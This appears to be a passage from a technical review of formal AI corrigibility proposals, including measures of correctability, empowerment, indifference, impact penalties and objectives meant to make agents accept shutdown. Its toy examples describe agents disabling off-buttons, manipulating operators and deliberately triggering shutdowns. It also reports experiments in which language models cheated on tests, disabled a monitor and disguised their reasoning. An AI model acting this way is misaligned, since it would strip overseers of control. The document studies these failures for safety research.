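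Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an ideal agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic computable environment. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown, and it does refute the claim that every such agent must. But the definition covers only how interruptions affect learning, and they assume the designers have already given the agent the right reward function. An agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it again also has no reason to prepare for an interruption. The warehouse robot will keep going out in the rain, and it won't put down a heavy box when someone walks towards it with the remote control.

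## Measuring how much correction remains possible

An AI can accept some corrections and still leave the human with little control. In Turner's painted room, the AI that toggled the terminal on turn 2 allowed one correction by the human and then blocked the rest, while manipulation at 70 per cent strength blocked most but not all of her attempts. Comparing such AIs requires a measure of how much correction remains possible.

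### Counting policies in bits

Turner's measure, policy-modification corrigibility, comes from information theory, which measures information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of four equally likely things takes two such questions, or 2 bits, and picking out one of N takes log₂ N bits. When one answer is more likely than the other, the answer gives less information on average, such as 0.47 bits for a 90/10 split.

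The *mutual information* between two things is the average number of bits learned about one by finding out the other. Suppose an observer knows the state of the painted room and the AI's present policy, but not which policy the human is following. Some turns later, the observer looks up the AI's policy. The observer can work out which policy the human was following if each one would have led to a different AI policy, but learns nothing if the AI's policy would have been the same whatever the human did.

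What the observer learns also depends on how likely each human policy was at the start. Turner takes whichever probabilities give the largest result. Engineers do the same when they calculate a *channel capacity*, the most information that a telephone line can carry however people choose to use it. The policy-modification corrigibility of an AI's policy at time t, measured at a later time n, is therefore

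max I(human's policy at t; AI's policy at n),

where I is the mutual information, given the state and the AI's policy at t. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the policies that the human could think of. (Turner adapted this from an older measure called empowerment. Max Harms, whose work comes up below, uses the same word for something else.)

Suppose the human has two policies, one that enters "always persuade red" at the terminal and one that enters "always persuade blue". The AI's current policy is neither of these, and its manipulation cancels each attempt with probability 0.4. If the human's two policies are equally likely, the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which one she is using. After one attempt, there is a 60 per cent chance that the AI has a new policy, which removes the whole bit. Otherwise the AI keeps its old policy and the observer learns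 nothing. The measure is therefore 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 bits. An even split gives the maximum here. A 90/10 split, for example, would give only 0.6 × 0.47 = 0.28 bits.

If she keeps trying, the AI retains its old policy only if every attempt fails:

| Attempts before time n | Chance that all have failed | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 bits |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 bits |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.936 bits |

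Both new policies must differ from the old one. If one of her policies leaves the AI alone and the other enters a new policy, the measure after one attempt is only 0.41 bits, because an unchanged AI could mean either that she didn't try or that she tried and failed.

With the full terminal, the human can enter any of the AI's 4,096 policies. The score is 12 bits if nothing interferes and about 7.2 bits after one attempt against the same manipulation. If she can think of only 16 of those policies, the 12 bits fall to 4. The score is 0 if the AI disables the terminal on turn 1, or if it manipulates her so thoroughly that she enters the same new policy whatever she had planned.

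### What a high score can hide

The measure shows whether different human policies lead to different AI policies, but not whether the human gets the policy she asked for. Turner points out that an AI could install the opposite of whatever she enters. If entering "persuade red" installs "persuade blue", and entering "persuade blue" installs "persuade red", the observer can still work out what she entered, so the AI receives the maximum score.

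The measure also doesn't account for harm to the human when she corrects the AI. In Turner's extreme case, the AI kills her just before adopting the policy she communicated, and scores highly because her policy determined the AI's. Readers of *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* added other cases. In one, an AI locks a person in a box with a computer that gives her complete control over its policy once she enters a password. In another, an AI will do anything she asks if she first enters its torture chamber. Both AIs can score well because the measure takes the maximum over every policy she could think of, including those she would never follow.

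The measure gives a choice among bad policies as much weight as a choice among good ones, and there are usually more bad ones. One reader imagined 10³⁰ good AI policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. An AI that lets the human install any good policy but no bad one scores about 100 bits, while an AI that lets her install any bad policy but no good one scores about 166. The reader proposed weighting the possible changes by how much people would want them. This seems necessary, but it loses one advantage of the original measure, which doesn't require anyone to know what the human values.

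An AI can also score well by accepting changes that have no effect on what it does. In the painted room, each of its 4,096 policies specifies one of eight actions for each of four situations, so each situation contributes 3 bits. Two of the situations arise only when the terminal is off. Suppose nobody ever turns it off, and the AI steers the human into rewriting only the entries for those two situations. It scores 6 bits, although she has no influence on its behavior. An AI that let her choose only between forcing red and forcing blue would score 1 bit. Turner replies in part that the steering does lower the score if she has every AI policy available, and here it falls from 12 bits to 6. But the measure still wrongly ranks the first AI above the second.

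The last difficulty is choosing n. In the two-policy example, the same AI scores 0.6 or 0.936 depending on how long the modeller waits. A larger n can also give a lower score. An AI that accepts a new policy on turn 3 and restores its old one from a backup on turn 10 scores well at turn 5 and 0 at turn 11. The score also depends on the starting turn. The AI that toggles the terminal during turn 2 gets the full 12 bits if the measurement runs from turn 1 to turn 3, but 0 if it starts on turn 3, unless the policy that she installed turns the terminal back on. One reader noted that anyone who wants to put the measure into an AI's objective has to fix n or add up the scores for many values of n. For measurement alone, it is probably best to plot the score against n from several starting turns.

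Turner again replied that he was proposing a measurement, not a solution. He had already written that the measure is hard to compute and "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against". This answers the objections about the torture chamber and the irrelevant entries, at least where the concern is that an AI would seek them out to raise its score. It is a weaker answer to the objection about good and bad policies, because the scores of 166 and 100 bits would still mislead someone who only wants to compare two existing AIs.

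### Whether outcomes follow orders

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) argues for AIs whose only goal is to empower a designated person to guide and correct them. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had tried to define this goal mathematically in 2024. His measure concerns outcomes rather than policies. A person has power over something, such as her diet, to the extent that her desires affect it through her actions.

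In his example, a queen orders dinner from her servants. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values broccoli at −50, cake at 10 and pizza at 80. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time and each of the other dishes 5 per cent. The servants may also read her body language, which reveals what she wants even when her order doesn't.

Harms calls her power in one situation, with one set of values, her *local power*:

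(average value of the meal when the order comes from her own values and the body language from random values)
− (average value when both come from the same random values).

Both averages score the meal by her own values. The random values give each dish a whole number from −100 to 100, all equally likely. She can influence the servants only through her order in the first average and not at all in the second, so the difference between the two measures how much her order is worth to her.

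Suppose the servants ignore body language and bring the dish she ordered 70 per cent of the time, and each of the others 15 per cent of the time. Pizza arrives with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.645, and cake and broccoli with probability 0.1775 each. The meal is worth 0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5. If somebody with random values had placed the order, each dish would be equally likely, for an average of 13.3. Here are the results for this and two other kinds of servant:

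| Servants | Her order | Random order | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Ignore her order and serve the favourite that her body language reveals | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

The real queen does best with the last servants, who bring her pizza every time. Harms still wants them to score 0, because nothing she does affects what they bring. If they are wrong about what she wants, she can't correct them. Her power is also 0 if the servants manipulate her into ordering pizza, because she would then give the same order whatever her values were.

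*Power*, without "local", is the average of local power across the values that the person might have had. Harms fixes the probabilities of those values in advance, giving simpler values more weight, rather than using the AI's real beliefs about her. If the measure used those beliefs, an AI could often raise her measured power by making her values more random.

An AI's *empowerment* of a person is her expected power under its policy minus her expected power if it does nothing. Maximising this would not stop the AI from rewriting her values, because power is an average over all the values she might have and doesn't depend on those she does have. So Harms multiplies empowerment by a similarity score, which compares her likely values under the AI's policy with her likely values if the AI did nothing. The score is 1 if they are the same and approaches 0 as they diverge.

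An AI that adds 40 to her power and leaves her values alone scores 40. If it could add 60 by changing her values to a similarity of 0.5, it would score only 30, so it leaves them alone. But if the change added 100, the AI would score 50 and would make the change. A large enough gain in power can therefore outweigh the penalty for changing someone's values.

The product is also a misleading measure when empowerment is negative. An AI that takes 20 from her power without changing her values scores −20. An AI that also changes her values, reducing the similarity to 0.5, scores −10, which looks better. Harms's separate *manipulation* score avoids this problem. It adds 1 to any loss of power, divides by the similarity and subtracts 1, which gives 20 for the first AI and 41 for the second.

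Harms considered the similarity score the crudest part of his proposal. An AI scores lower if it teaches someone the history of philosophy and she changes her mind as a result. It could also score lower for protecting her from other people's manipulation, since her values would then differ from those she would have had without the AI's protection.

### Old orders and early shutdown

In a game with only one human action, the measure does reward an AI for obeying a shutdown order. Even if the AI is almost certain that the person wants it off, it doesn't shut down right away, because once off, it couldn't respond if she asked for something else. It helps her express what she wants, waits for the order and then obeys. This one-action game leaves out the useful work that an AI should do before anyone switches it off, so Harms extended the measure to many steps by averaging the scores for each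 step.

Every order keeps counting in this average, even after the person replaces it. Suppose the person beside the parcel robot asks for the parcels in order of size on each of the first six days and by postcode on the last four, and the robot puts them in their final order only at the end. If every day's order counts equally, the average favours sorting by size, six to four. If she asks for paperclips at the first step, and making paperclips is the best way to satisfy what she wanted at that step, the AI has an incentive to make them for the rest of the run, however often she says that she has changed her mind.

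The average also discourages shutdown before the end. If she tells the robot to shut down on day 3 of 10, obeying increases her power that day but reduces it on the remaining seven, when she has no robot to command. The robot can't account for the likelihood that she will still want it off, because the measure uses random values for her on each of those days. For the same reason, an AI may refuse to use up resources that she has told it to spend.

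The comparison with an AI that does nothing also becomes stranger over a long run. People would probably have replaced an AI that did nothing, and the replacement might have changed people's values. In that case, the real AI scores better if it makes the same changes itself.

Harms proposed giving the present much more weight than the past or future. A real machine has to infer the time from clocks and memories, so it can't be certain of it, but it could weight each step by the probability that the step is happening now. A robot that is 95 per cent sure it is day 7 would give that day's order 95 per cent of the weight, so the sixth "by size" order would no longer count for much against the first "by postcode" order. He also suggested comparing the AI's policy with one that does nothing at the present moment only, which would remove most of the incentive to copy what a replacement might have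 done.

A reader asked whether an AI that cares only about today's order would rewrite itself so that it would keep serving that order tomorrow. Harms thought it would do so only if the person's action showed that she wanted this. He conceded that there would be a problem if nearly everyone who would say "make paperclips" valued nothing but paperclips, because the AI would then take the order as a request to ignore her later orders.

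### How the measure rewards ruin

Harms warned in 2024 that his formulas were certainly wrong somewhere and should not be central to training any powerful AI. He thought training an AI to imitate well-chosen examples would be safer. Potham and Harms nevertheless included training on a formal corrigibility metric among five methods to test, citing his 2024 work. Later in 2025, Harms withdrew the formula after finding that an AI could maximise it by making the world as bad as possible.

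Subtracting the second average is a problem because an AI can raise the difference by making that average worse instead of improving the first. The order and the body language always agree in the second average, where they come from the same random values, but usually disagree in the first, where they come from different values. An AI that can see the order and the body language can therefore tell the two cases apart, obeying when they disagree and doing harm when they agree.

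Consider a simpler dinner with three equally likely kinds of queen, each with a different favourite dish. A queen values her favourite at 90, the other two dishes at 0 and poison at −100, and she always orders her favourite. With obedient servants, the first average is 90. The second is 30, because a random order is her favourite a third of the time, so her power is 90 − 30 = 60.

Now suppose the servants bring what the queen orders when her order disagrees with her body language, and poison when the two agree. In the first average, they agree by chance a third of the time, so the meal is worth (2/3) × 90 − (1/3) × 100 = 26.7. In the second, they always agree, so it is worth −100. Her power is now 126.7, more than twice her power with the obedient servants, even though a real queen's order and body language always agree and she therefore gets poison at every meal.

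In this example, the servants see one of nine combinations of order and body language and bring one of four things, so they could follow any of 4⁹ = 262,144 fixed rules. The poisoning rule scores highest. A short program could have found it by trying every rule, but Harms came across the flaw while working on a toy problem that a reader had set him. He noted that none of the researchers who read the original had pointed out the flaw, though few had checked the mathematics closely.

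He considered two repairs. The first drops the subtraction and keeps only the first average. The second keeps it, but draws the order and the body language in the subtracted average from separate random values, so that they no longer always agree. Both put the obedient servants ahead in this example:

| Servants | Original measure | No subtraction | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 60 | 90 | 60 |
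| Poison when order and body language agree | 126.7 | 26.7 | 40 |

Harms was satisfied with neither repair. The first removes the subtraction, but then an AI that receives an unclear order does best by serving the values people most commonly have. If most of those values favour gathering resources, the AI may gather them until somebody clarifies the order. The second repair is more complicated, keeps the minus sign and, in his view, no longer expresses what it means to have power. He recommended discarding the formalism except as a cautionary tale.

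The original idea behind the formula holds up better than the formula itself. The flaw arises only when the AI has a second source of information about what the human wants, which lets it recognise when her order is sincere. If the servants see only the order and answer every order with poison, both averages become −100 and her power falls from 60 to 0. But an AI without such a source is hardly realistic, and Harms included body language to cover AIs that act on what they know about a person without waiting for her to ask.

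### Whether the human is worse off

Turner had taken a different approach in 2020, with *non-obstruction*. An AI is non-obstructive for a chosen set of goals if the human would do at least as well with the AI on as with it off, whichever of those goals she had. To test this, the modeller works out what the human would do if she had each goal, then compares how well she would achieve it with the AI on and off.

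In his example, a human can choose between donuts and dogs if she leaves the AI off. If she turns it on, the AI chooses instead, and it can also choose pancakes. An AI that always chooses pancakes obstructs anyone who prefers donuts or dogs to pancakes, so it is non-obstructive for two of the six possible rankings of the three outcomes. An AI that always chooses donuts is non-obstructive for the three rankings that put donuts above dogs. An AI that asks her first and does as she says is non-obstructive for all six.

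Turner thinks people want corrigibility mostly because it leads to non-obstruction. If they can correct an AI whenever it starts to do something they dislike, turning it on shouldn't leave them much worse off, whatever their goals are. But an AI can have either property without the other. An AI that acts too fast for anyone to stop may accept every correction and still be obstructive, while one that gives people a great deal of money and then can't be corrected may obstruct no one. Turner accepts this second case in the model, but he expects that in practice people will want to be able to correct an AI, because they can't be sure in advance that it is harmless.

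Whether an AI counts as non-obstructive depends on what it is compared with. Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction compares letting the AI continue with shutting it down after it has acted, while Turner's compares turning it on with never having turned it on. The parcel robot, for example, has made itself indispensable by taking over the heating, so the person gets −5 if it continues and −20 if she shuts it down. It is non-obstructive by Carey and Everitt's comparison, since −5 is better than −20, but obstructive by Turner's if she would have had 0 without it.

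Turner's comparison has its own weakness. If leaving this AI off meant that somebody else's AI would soon kill everyone, this AI could kill everyone and still pass, because nobody would be worse off than if it had stayed off. Turner considers that a silly baseline, but a modeller still has to specify a better one, including what other AIs do.

The requirement that no goal should suffer can also rule out good AIs. An AI that takes 1 from one goal and adds 10 to each of ten others counts as obstructive, while one that adds 1 to the first goal and nothing to the rest does not. After a reader objected, Turner suggested a margin, so that an AI would pass if, for every goal, the human could still achieve, say, 98 per cent of what she could without it. That permits small sacrifices, such as waiting while people think about what they want, but the size of the margin is a matter of judgment. Whether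 an AI counts as obstructive also depends on how competent the human is. If she would pursue some goal badly with the AI's help and well without it, the AI is obstructive for that goal even if it gives her everything she asks for.

### Choosing among the measures

Policy-modification corrigibility measures, in bits, how many distinct policies the human could still cause the AI to follow by some later time. Harms tried to measure how strongly the outcome depends on what she asks for. Non-obstruction tests whether, for any of the goals she might have, she would have been better off leaving the AI switched off.

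They disagree even about the queen's dinner. Suppose that without servants she would eat one of the three ordinary dishes at random. The first three rows below describe servants who follow a fixed rule, and the others describe an AI with a terminal:

| Case | Policy-modification corrigibility | Harms's original power | Non-obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bring what she orders | 0 | Positive | Passes |
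| Ignore her order and serve the favourite that her body language reveals | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Poison her when order and body language agree | 0 | Highest possible | Fails |
| The AI installs the opposite of what she enters | Full score | Negative, unless she learns to enter the opposite | Fails, with the same exception |
| The AI lets her choose only among bad policies | High | Positive if she prefers some to others | Fails if she would do better with the AI off |

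The servants in the first row are obedient but still score 0 for correctability, because their rule is "bring what she orders" and no order changes that rule. Turner says explicitly that an AI with a fixed policy of copying the human's movements isn't correctable in his sense, however closely it copies her.

For a model of an AI assistant, the result therefore depends on where the modeller draws the line between the AI's policy and the state. If the user's instructions are part of the state, an assistant that follows every instruction perfectly scores 0, because its policy never changes. If they are part of the policy, each instruction gives the assistant a new policy, so it scores highly. The first version is suited to asking whether developers could still retrain the system, and the second to asking whether a user can redirect it halfway through a task.

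## Choosing an objective under which the AI accepts correction

An AI that defers because it is unsure what the human wants may stop deferring once it becomes confident. Several researchers have therefore looked for objectives under which an AI accepts correction however confident it is, and most of them want this to hold whatever goal the AI starts with. Such an objective has to remove the AI's incentives to block a correction, to manipulate the person who would make it, and to delay the correction, as the AI that tied the operator's shoelaces did. It should also leave the AI useful, since a robot that never moves would not block, manipulate or delay either.

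The parcel robot example makes the proposals easy to compare. The robot gets 10 for a full run and faces a 0.3 chance that the button is pressed. Without a remedy, it expects 7 from leaving the button alone, 8.5 from misleading the person (which takes 0.5 off its reward) and 9 from disabling the button (which takes off 1).

### Compensating the AI for a press

Under the indifference method, which Stuart Armstrong proposed, an AI that somebody shuts down receives compensation for the reward it loses. Soares and colleagues studied a version in their three-step game. The compensation depends on the AI's first action, a:

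f(a) = (expected task reward if nobody presses, given a) − (expected shutdown score if somebody presses, given a).

The shutdown score is a separate reward that replaces the task reward after a press. Suppose it is 0 for shutting down and −5 for carrying on. If the robot leaves the button alone, the compensation is 10 − 0 = 10. After a press, the robot then gets 10 for shutting down and 5 for carrying on, so it shuts down. It also gets 10 if nobody presses the button, so its expected reward is 10 whatever the chance of a press. Misleading the person is now worth 9.5 and disabling the button is worth 9, so the robot does neither.

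Fixed compensation of 10 would work equally well at first but could become too small. If ten more parcels arrived, leaving the button alone would be worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17, while disabling it would be worth 19. The compensation therefore has to change with the value the robot expects if the button isn't pressed, and in a longer game it must be specified for every possible history. Adjusting the compensation this way also removes the robot's motive to delay the press, because the robot expects the same total whether the press comes after three parcels or six.

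Soares and colleagues prove that an AI with this objective won't give up any task reward to change the probability that somebody presses the button. Until it learns whether somebody has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an AI that cares only about its task and believes that nobody will press it.

An AI that acts on this belief has no reason to maintain anything that matters only after a press. Suppose the parcel robot builds a helper, and fitting it with a stop receiver would reduce the robot's reward by 0.1. Without the receiver, the helper would keep running after a press, which the designers score at −1,000. The robot still leaves the receiver out, because its compensation for a press rises to 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, which cancels the −1,000. It therefore expects 10 without the receiver and 9.9 with it. The robot would make the same choice however small the reduction in reward and however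 bad the consequences of leaving the receiver out.

The AI can also gain by arranging for its button to be pressed after bad news. In an example from the 2015 paper, a coin toss is worth 10 to the AI if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the AI could first build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which is worth 10, so the compensation for a press is also based on 10, and the AI expects 10 from building the arm. If it can't reach the button, it might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people press the button for it.

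Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might solve this second problem. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes one such approach, in which the reward depends on what would have happened if the AI had followed a default policy. The AI can't influence that hypothetical event. For the parcel robot, this might be whether the person would have pressed the button if the robot had sorted slowly and carefully. If the real robot crushes boxes and she presses the button because of that, her press doesn't affect the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this method is unsuitable when people want actual control over the AI.

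They also extend compensation to changes of goal. In their example, a robot at a concert hands out wristbands to adults at the door and later sells drinks to people wearing them. Its guesses from appearance about who is an adult are right two thirds of the time. Human staff check 1 per cent of the people it doesn't check itself. Each mistake they find reduces its reward by 1, and each drink it sells to someone with a wristband adds 1. The robot gives everyone a wristband because it expects a reward of about 0.99 per visitor from doing so, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look like adults.

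The remedy is to change the robot's reward function between the two jobs and add a corrective reward at that moment. The corrective reward equals the reward the robot would have expected under the old function minus the reward it expects under the new one. The profit from drinks then cancels out, leaving only the penalties for mistakes at the door, which average 1/300 for the honest policy and 1/200 for giving everyone a wristband. The robot now does the first job honestly and still sells drinks afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove in general that the AI acts optimally for the old reward function before the change and for the new one after it.

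The designers don't need to understand the AI's reward function to use this method, and the AI does its ordinary task as well as before. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the corrective term is unstable, because an AI that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which should make the term more stable but doesn't give the AI a reason to keep its helpers under control.

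### Penalising changes in what the AI could achieve

*Attainable utility preservation* keeps the AI's task reward but subtracts a penalty when an action changes how well the AI could pursue other goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the AI a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the AI compares the most reward it could collect after taking an action with the most it could collect after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, divided by a scale factor and multiplied by a weight λ.

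The penalty has to cover increases in what the AI could achieve as well as decreases. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the AI can't then achieve much for any goal, so avoiding shutdown increases what it could achieve for nearly all of them. A penalty that covered only decreases would miss this.

Turner tested the method in several small grid environments. In one, called Correction, the AI gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal but is shut down after two steps unless it disables an off switch. It can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is that it fails its task.

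A version that compared only single actions disabled the switch, because of a delayed effect. Take an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step on which the AI is running, with a discount factor of 0.996. If the AI disables the switch on the first step, it can collect 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so Turner puts that option at 249. The difference is only 1. After scaling and a weight of 0.67, the penalty is about 0.003, far less than the reward for the goal. (By his definitions the AI is running during the first step in both cases, so the difference should arguably be 0, which makes the problem slightly worse.)

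Looking further ahead fixes this. The AI compares "disable, then do nothing" with "do nothing throughout", up to the ninth step. By then it is running in the first case and off in the second, so the auxiliary values are 250 and 0 and the penalty is large. With this change, the AI left the switch alone and also got the best outcome in the other four environments.

The penalty applies however the AI avoids shutdown, whether by persuasion, delay or force, but only if doing nothing would lead to shutdown within the period the AI considers. Suppose the person would press the parcel robot's button only if the robot started throwing boxes. Disabling the button first would leave the robot's prospects about the same as doing nothing, so the robot could disable it with little or no penalty and then start throwing boxes.

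A higher weight doesn't solve this, and it makes the AI less useful. The version without lookahead left the switch alone only when the weight λ was above 1. At those weights, the AI never reached the goal in any environment, because doing so ended the episode and left it unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. Turner presents the method as a way to make an AI easier to correct when its designers have made a mistake in the reward, so this passivity is partly intended.

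### Scoring the AI as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to turn almost any goal into one under which the AI accepts updates, where an update is a change to its goal or a shutdown. The original goal must not place value on which goal the AI has. The construction has four steps:

1. Let the AI refuse any update at no cost, so that every action comes in an accepting and a refusing version.
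2. For each action, estimate the total future reward under the original goal if the AI refuses updates.
3. Use that estimate as the immediate reward for choosing either version, and set the discount factor to 0 so that nothing later counts.
4. Add a small bonus δ for choosing the accepting version.

Here are the values for the parcel robot with δ = 0.1:

| Robot's action | Original goal, refusing | Original goal, accepting | New goal, refusing | New goal, accepting |
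|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Mislead the person | 9.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| Disable the button | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.1 |

Because the robot is free to refuse correction, it gains nothing by disabling the button, and the bonus then makes it accept. It gets the bonus whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to cause a press.

This resembles the indifference method, but it handles the coin toss correctly. If the AI builds the arm and the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button. The AI is scored as if it had refused that press and kept the tails outcome, which is worth 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching, and any effort spent on the arm lowers that value.

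Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the AI's best actions would stay the same even if updates sent through designated channels had no effect. His main theorem states that the new goal is corrigible and that, until somebody requests an update, the AI performs as well on the original goal as before. The theorem assumes that an action has the same consequences whichever goal the AI has. He also proves that no other corrigible goal performs better and that the AI accepts an override mid-action. Delaying a request brings no benefit because the score is already calculated as if the AI refuses it.

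The definition does not rule out all manipulation. If misleading the person saved time and was worth 10.5 to the robot, the robot would mislead her. Because it would do so even if her button had no effect, the goal still counts as corrigible. Hudson acknowledges that an AI may prevent a shutdown as a side effect of something else. The definition also protects only designated channels, so the robot may resist a person who pulls out the plug if nobody has designated the plug as a channel. If disabling the button did not lower the robot's payoff, the robot would be indifferent to doing it, so designers have to make tampering lower the payoff at least slightly.

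To keep new AIs correctable too, Hudson penalises actions that create uncorrectable ones. He assumes the designers have a list of those actions, which is a lot to assume when the AI can write software.

In his first experiment, based on the off-switch environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the AI passes two tiles that can trigger a shutdown. It should accept a shutdown from the one that is a designated channel and disable the other. The transformed goal produced this behaviour at a high rate, while ordinary training, bonuses for updates and a hard-coded rule to accept them almost never did. In a second experiment, an AI picking fruit could receive an update that stopped it picking unripe fruit. The transformed goal came closest to the intended behaviour, but a large bonus for updates did about as well. The main fault with the bonus was that the AI sometimes ignored ripe fruit beside it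 to get updated.

The third experiment used three language models and programming tests that a model can pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. The averages were:

| | Told to pass the tests | Also told how to disable the monitor | Given the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
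| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models cheated as often as before but almost stopped resisting detection, which is the effect the transformation should have on a bad goal. But Hudson gave them the new goal in a prompt, so the experiment mostly tests whether they follow a description of it. He expects training to instil the goal more reliably and leaves that to further work.

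The theorem also depends on an AI that cares only about the immediate score. If training produced an AI that wanted high scores over many steps, it would again lose something by being shut down. Hudson replies that caring only about the present is as reasonable a default as any, since an AI would need some training signal to learn a long-term goal. He also argues that the reward reinforces accepting correction even in an AI that isn't really maximising anything. That seems a fair case for trying the method, though the gridworld results can't show whether a more capable AI would remain short-sighted. A practical difficulty is that the AI has to learn what refusal would lead to, so Hudson suggests that an accepted update should sometimes fail to take effect during training.

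### Ranking five objectives

Nayebi builds obedience into the objective itself and gives it more weight than the task. His AI maximises a weighted sum of five scores, from the most important to the least:

1. *Deference*: +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting without it or for switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything the AI tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
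4. *Low impact*: a penalty like Turner's, based on the AI's beliefs about the state.
5. *Task reward*: any number between −B and B.

The weights must be far enough apart that lower-priority scores can't outweigh higher-priority ones. Suppose B is 10, the weights are 150, 80, 70, 60 and 1, and the smallest impact that the designers want to exclude scores −0.5. An AI that acts without waiting loses 2 × 150 = 300 on deference. It could gain at most 2 × 70 + 60 + 2 × 10 = 220 on truthfulness, impact and the task, so it waits.

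Nayebi proves that in one round of the partially observable off-switch game, the best policy for such an AI is always to wait, leave the switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and then do the task as well as it can. This holds however information is divided between the players, and even if the human makes mistakes.

Always waiting can lead to worse outcomes, as it did in the File Deletion Game, but there the loss disappears if the AI can tell the human which type of code it has. Nayebi could reply that his AI can avoid this loss because it can send messages. However, it still needs the human's approval for every action, which takes her time. The truthfulness score rules out lies but not selective reporting. For example, a parcel robot could mention every parcel it sorted well and leave out the broken ones.

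The single-round result tolerates some error. If the AI's learned scores and its planning are slightly wrong, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or has an irreversible effect is at most

(ε₁ + 4ε₂) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

Here ε₁ is the loss from imperfect planning, ε₂ is the largest error in the weighted sum, and the Δs are the margins by which the weights keep the scores in order. In the example, the margins are 80, 60 and 10. If ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.1, the chance of failure is at most about 6.5 per cent.

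The extension to several rounds is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. An AI might break a rule now to gain more later, and a shutdown would end its chance to earn deference points in later rounds. Nayebi therefore requires every margin to exceed the most that all later rounds could contribute, which is 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the largest possible score in a round. The third margin is always less than M/4, because the impact weight is the smallest of the four safety weights, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. With the weights above, M is 370 and γ must be below about 0.013, which means the next round can count for only about 1.3 per cent as much as the present one.

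Hudson's AI is short-sighted too, but its immediate reward includes an estimate of the long-term value of each action. Nayebi's AI has no such estimate, so at these discount factors it would neglect any task whose benefits come later.

The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.1, the formula multiplies the error by 111 for three rounds and by more than a billion for ten. A separate bound covers gradual loss of control, measured from 0 to 1. Over ten rounds, it guarantees only that the chance of losing more than half of that control is at most about 99 per cent. The guarantee that the human benefits on average holds only if the error is zero and the AI's expected task reward in the worst safe case is at least B, the highest task reward possible.

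Nayebi also proves a limit on checking AIs that somebody has tampered with. No program can decide, for every such AI and every environment, whether the AI will ever violate his conditions, because that program could also decide whether any given computer program ever stops, which is known to be impossible. An inspector can check a limited number of steps ahead in a reasonable time. This is useful for auditing, but it can't rule out that the AI will misbehave right after the last step checked.

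He describes the remaining work as ordinary machine learning, which means getting reliable signals for honesty and impact and setting the weights. That is reasonable for a single round, but for longer runs, accurate signals would not be enough without better bounds in the theorem.

### Refusing to compare long runs with short ones

Thornley proposes dropping Completeness, the assumption that an agent can rank any two courses of events. His agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers a long run with ten parcels to a long run with nine, but has no preference between either of these and a short run with three.

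To see how this affects tampering, suppose a press would stop the parcel robot after its third parcel, and the robot can try to disable the button at a cost of one parcel:

| | Chance of a short run | Parcels in a short run | Parcels in a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 30% | 3 | 10 |
| Try to disable it | 3% | 2 | 9 |

A robot that maximises expected parcels tries to disable the button, because trying raises the expected number from 7.9 to 8.79. A robot that compares only runs of equal length leaves the button alone, because disabling it makes both kinds of run worse. This second robot also gains nothing by delaying the stop, since stopping after six parcels instead of three only changes the run's length.

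Hudson objects that such an agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. Suppose the person has told the robot to shut down after one more step, and the shutdown has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The robot can label the parcel in its gripper, which is worth 1 if it shuts down, or rearrange the shelves, which is worth 20 if it keeps running. Labelling is better if the shutdown works and rearranging is better if it fails, so the robot has no preference and may spend its last step on the shelves. Hudson considers this both a loss of performance and a failure to ensure corrigibility.

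The fault is hard to remove without bringing back the original problem. If the robot weighted each length by its probability, it would label the parcel, but it would also have a reason to change those probabilities by tampering. Designers could fix the weights in advance, but the AI would then plan badly whenever the real probabilities were different. An agent with no preference between lengths might still tamper if it lost nothing by doing so, or mislead the person if that helped in runs of every length.

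### Putting the shutdown instruction first

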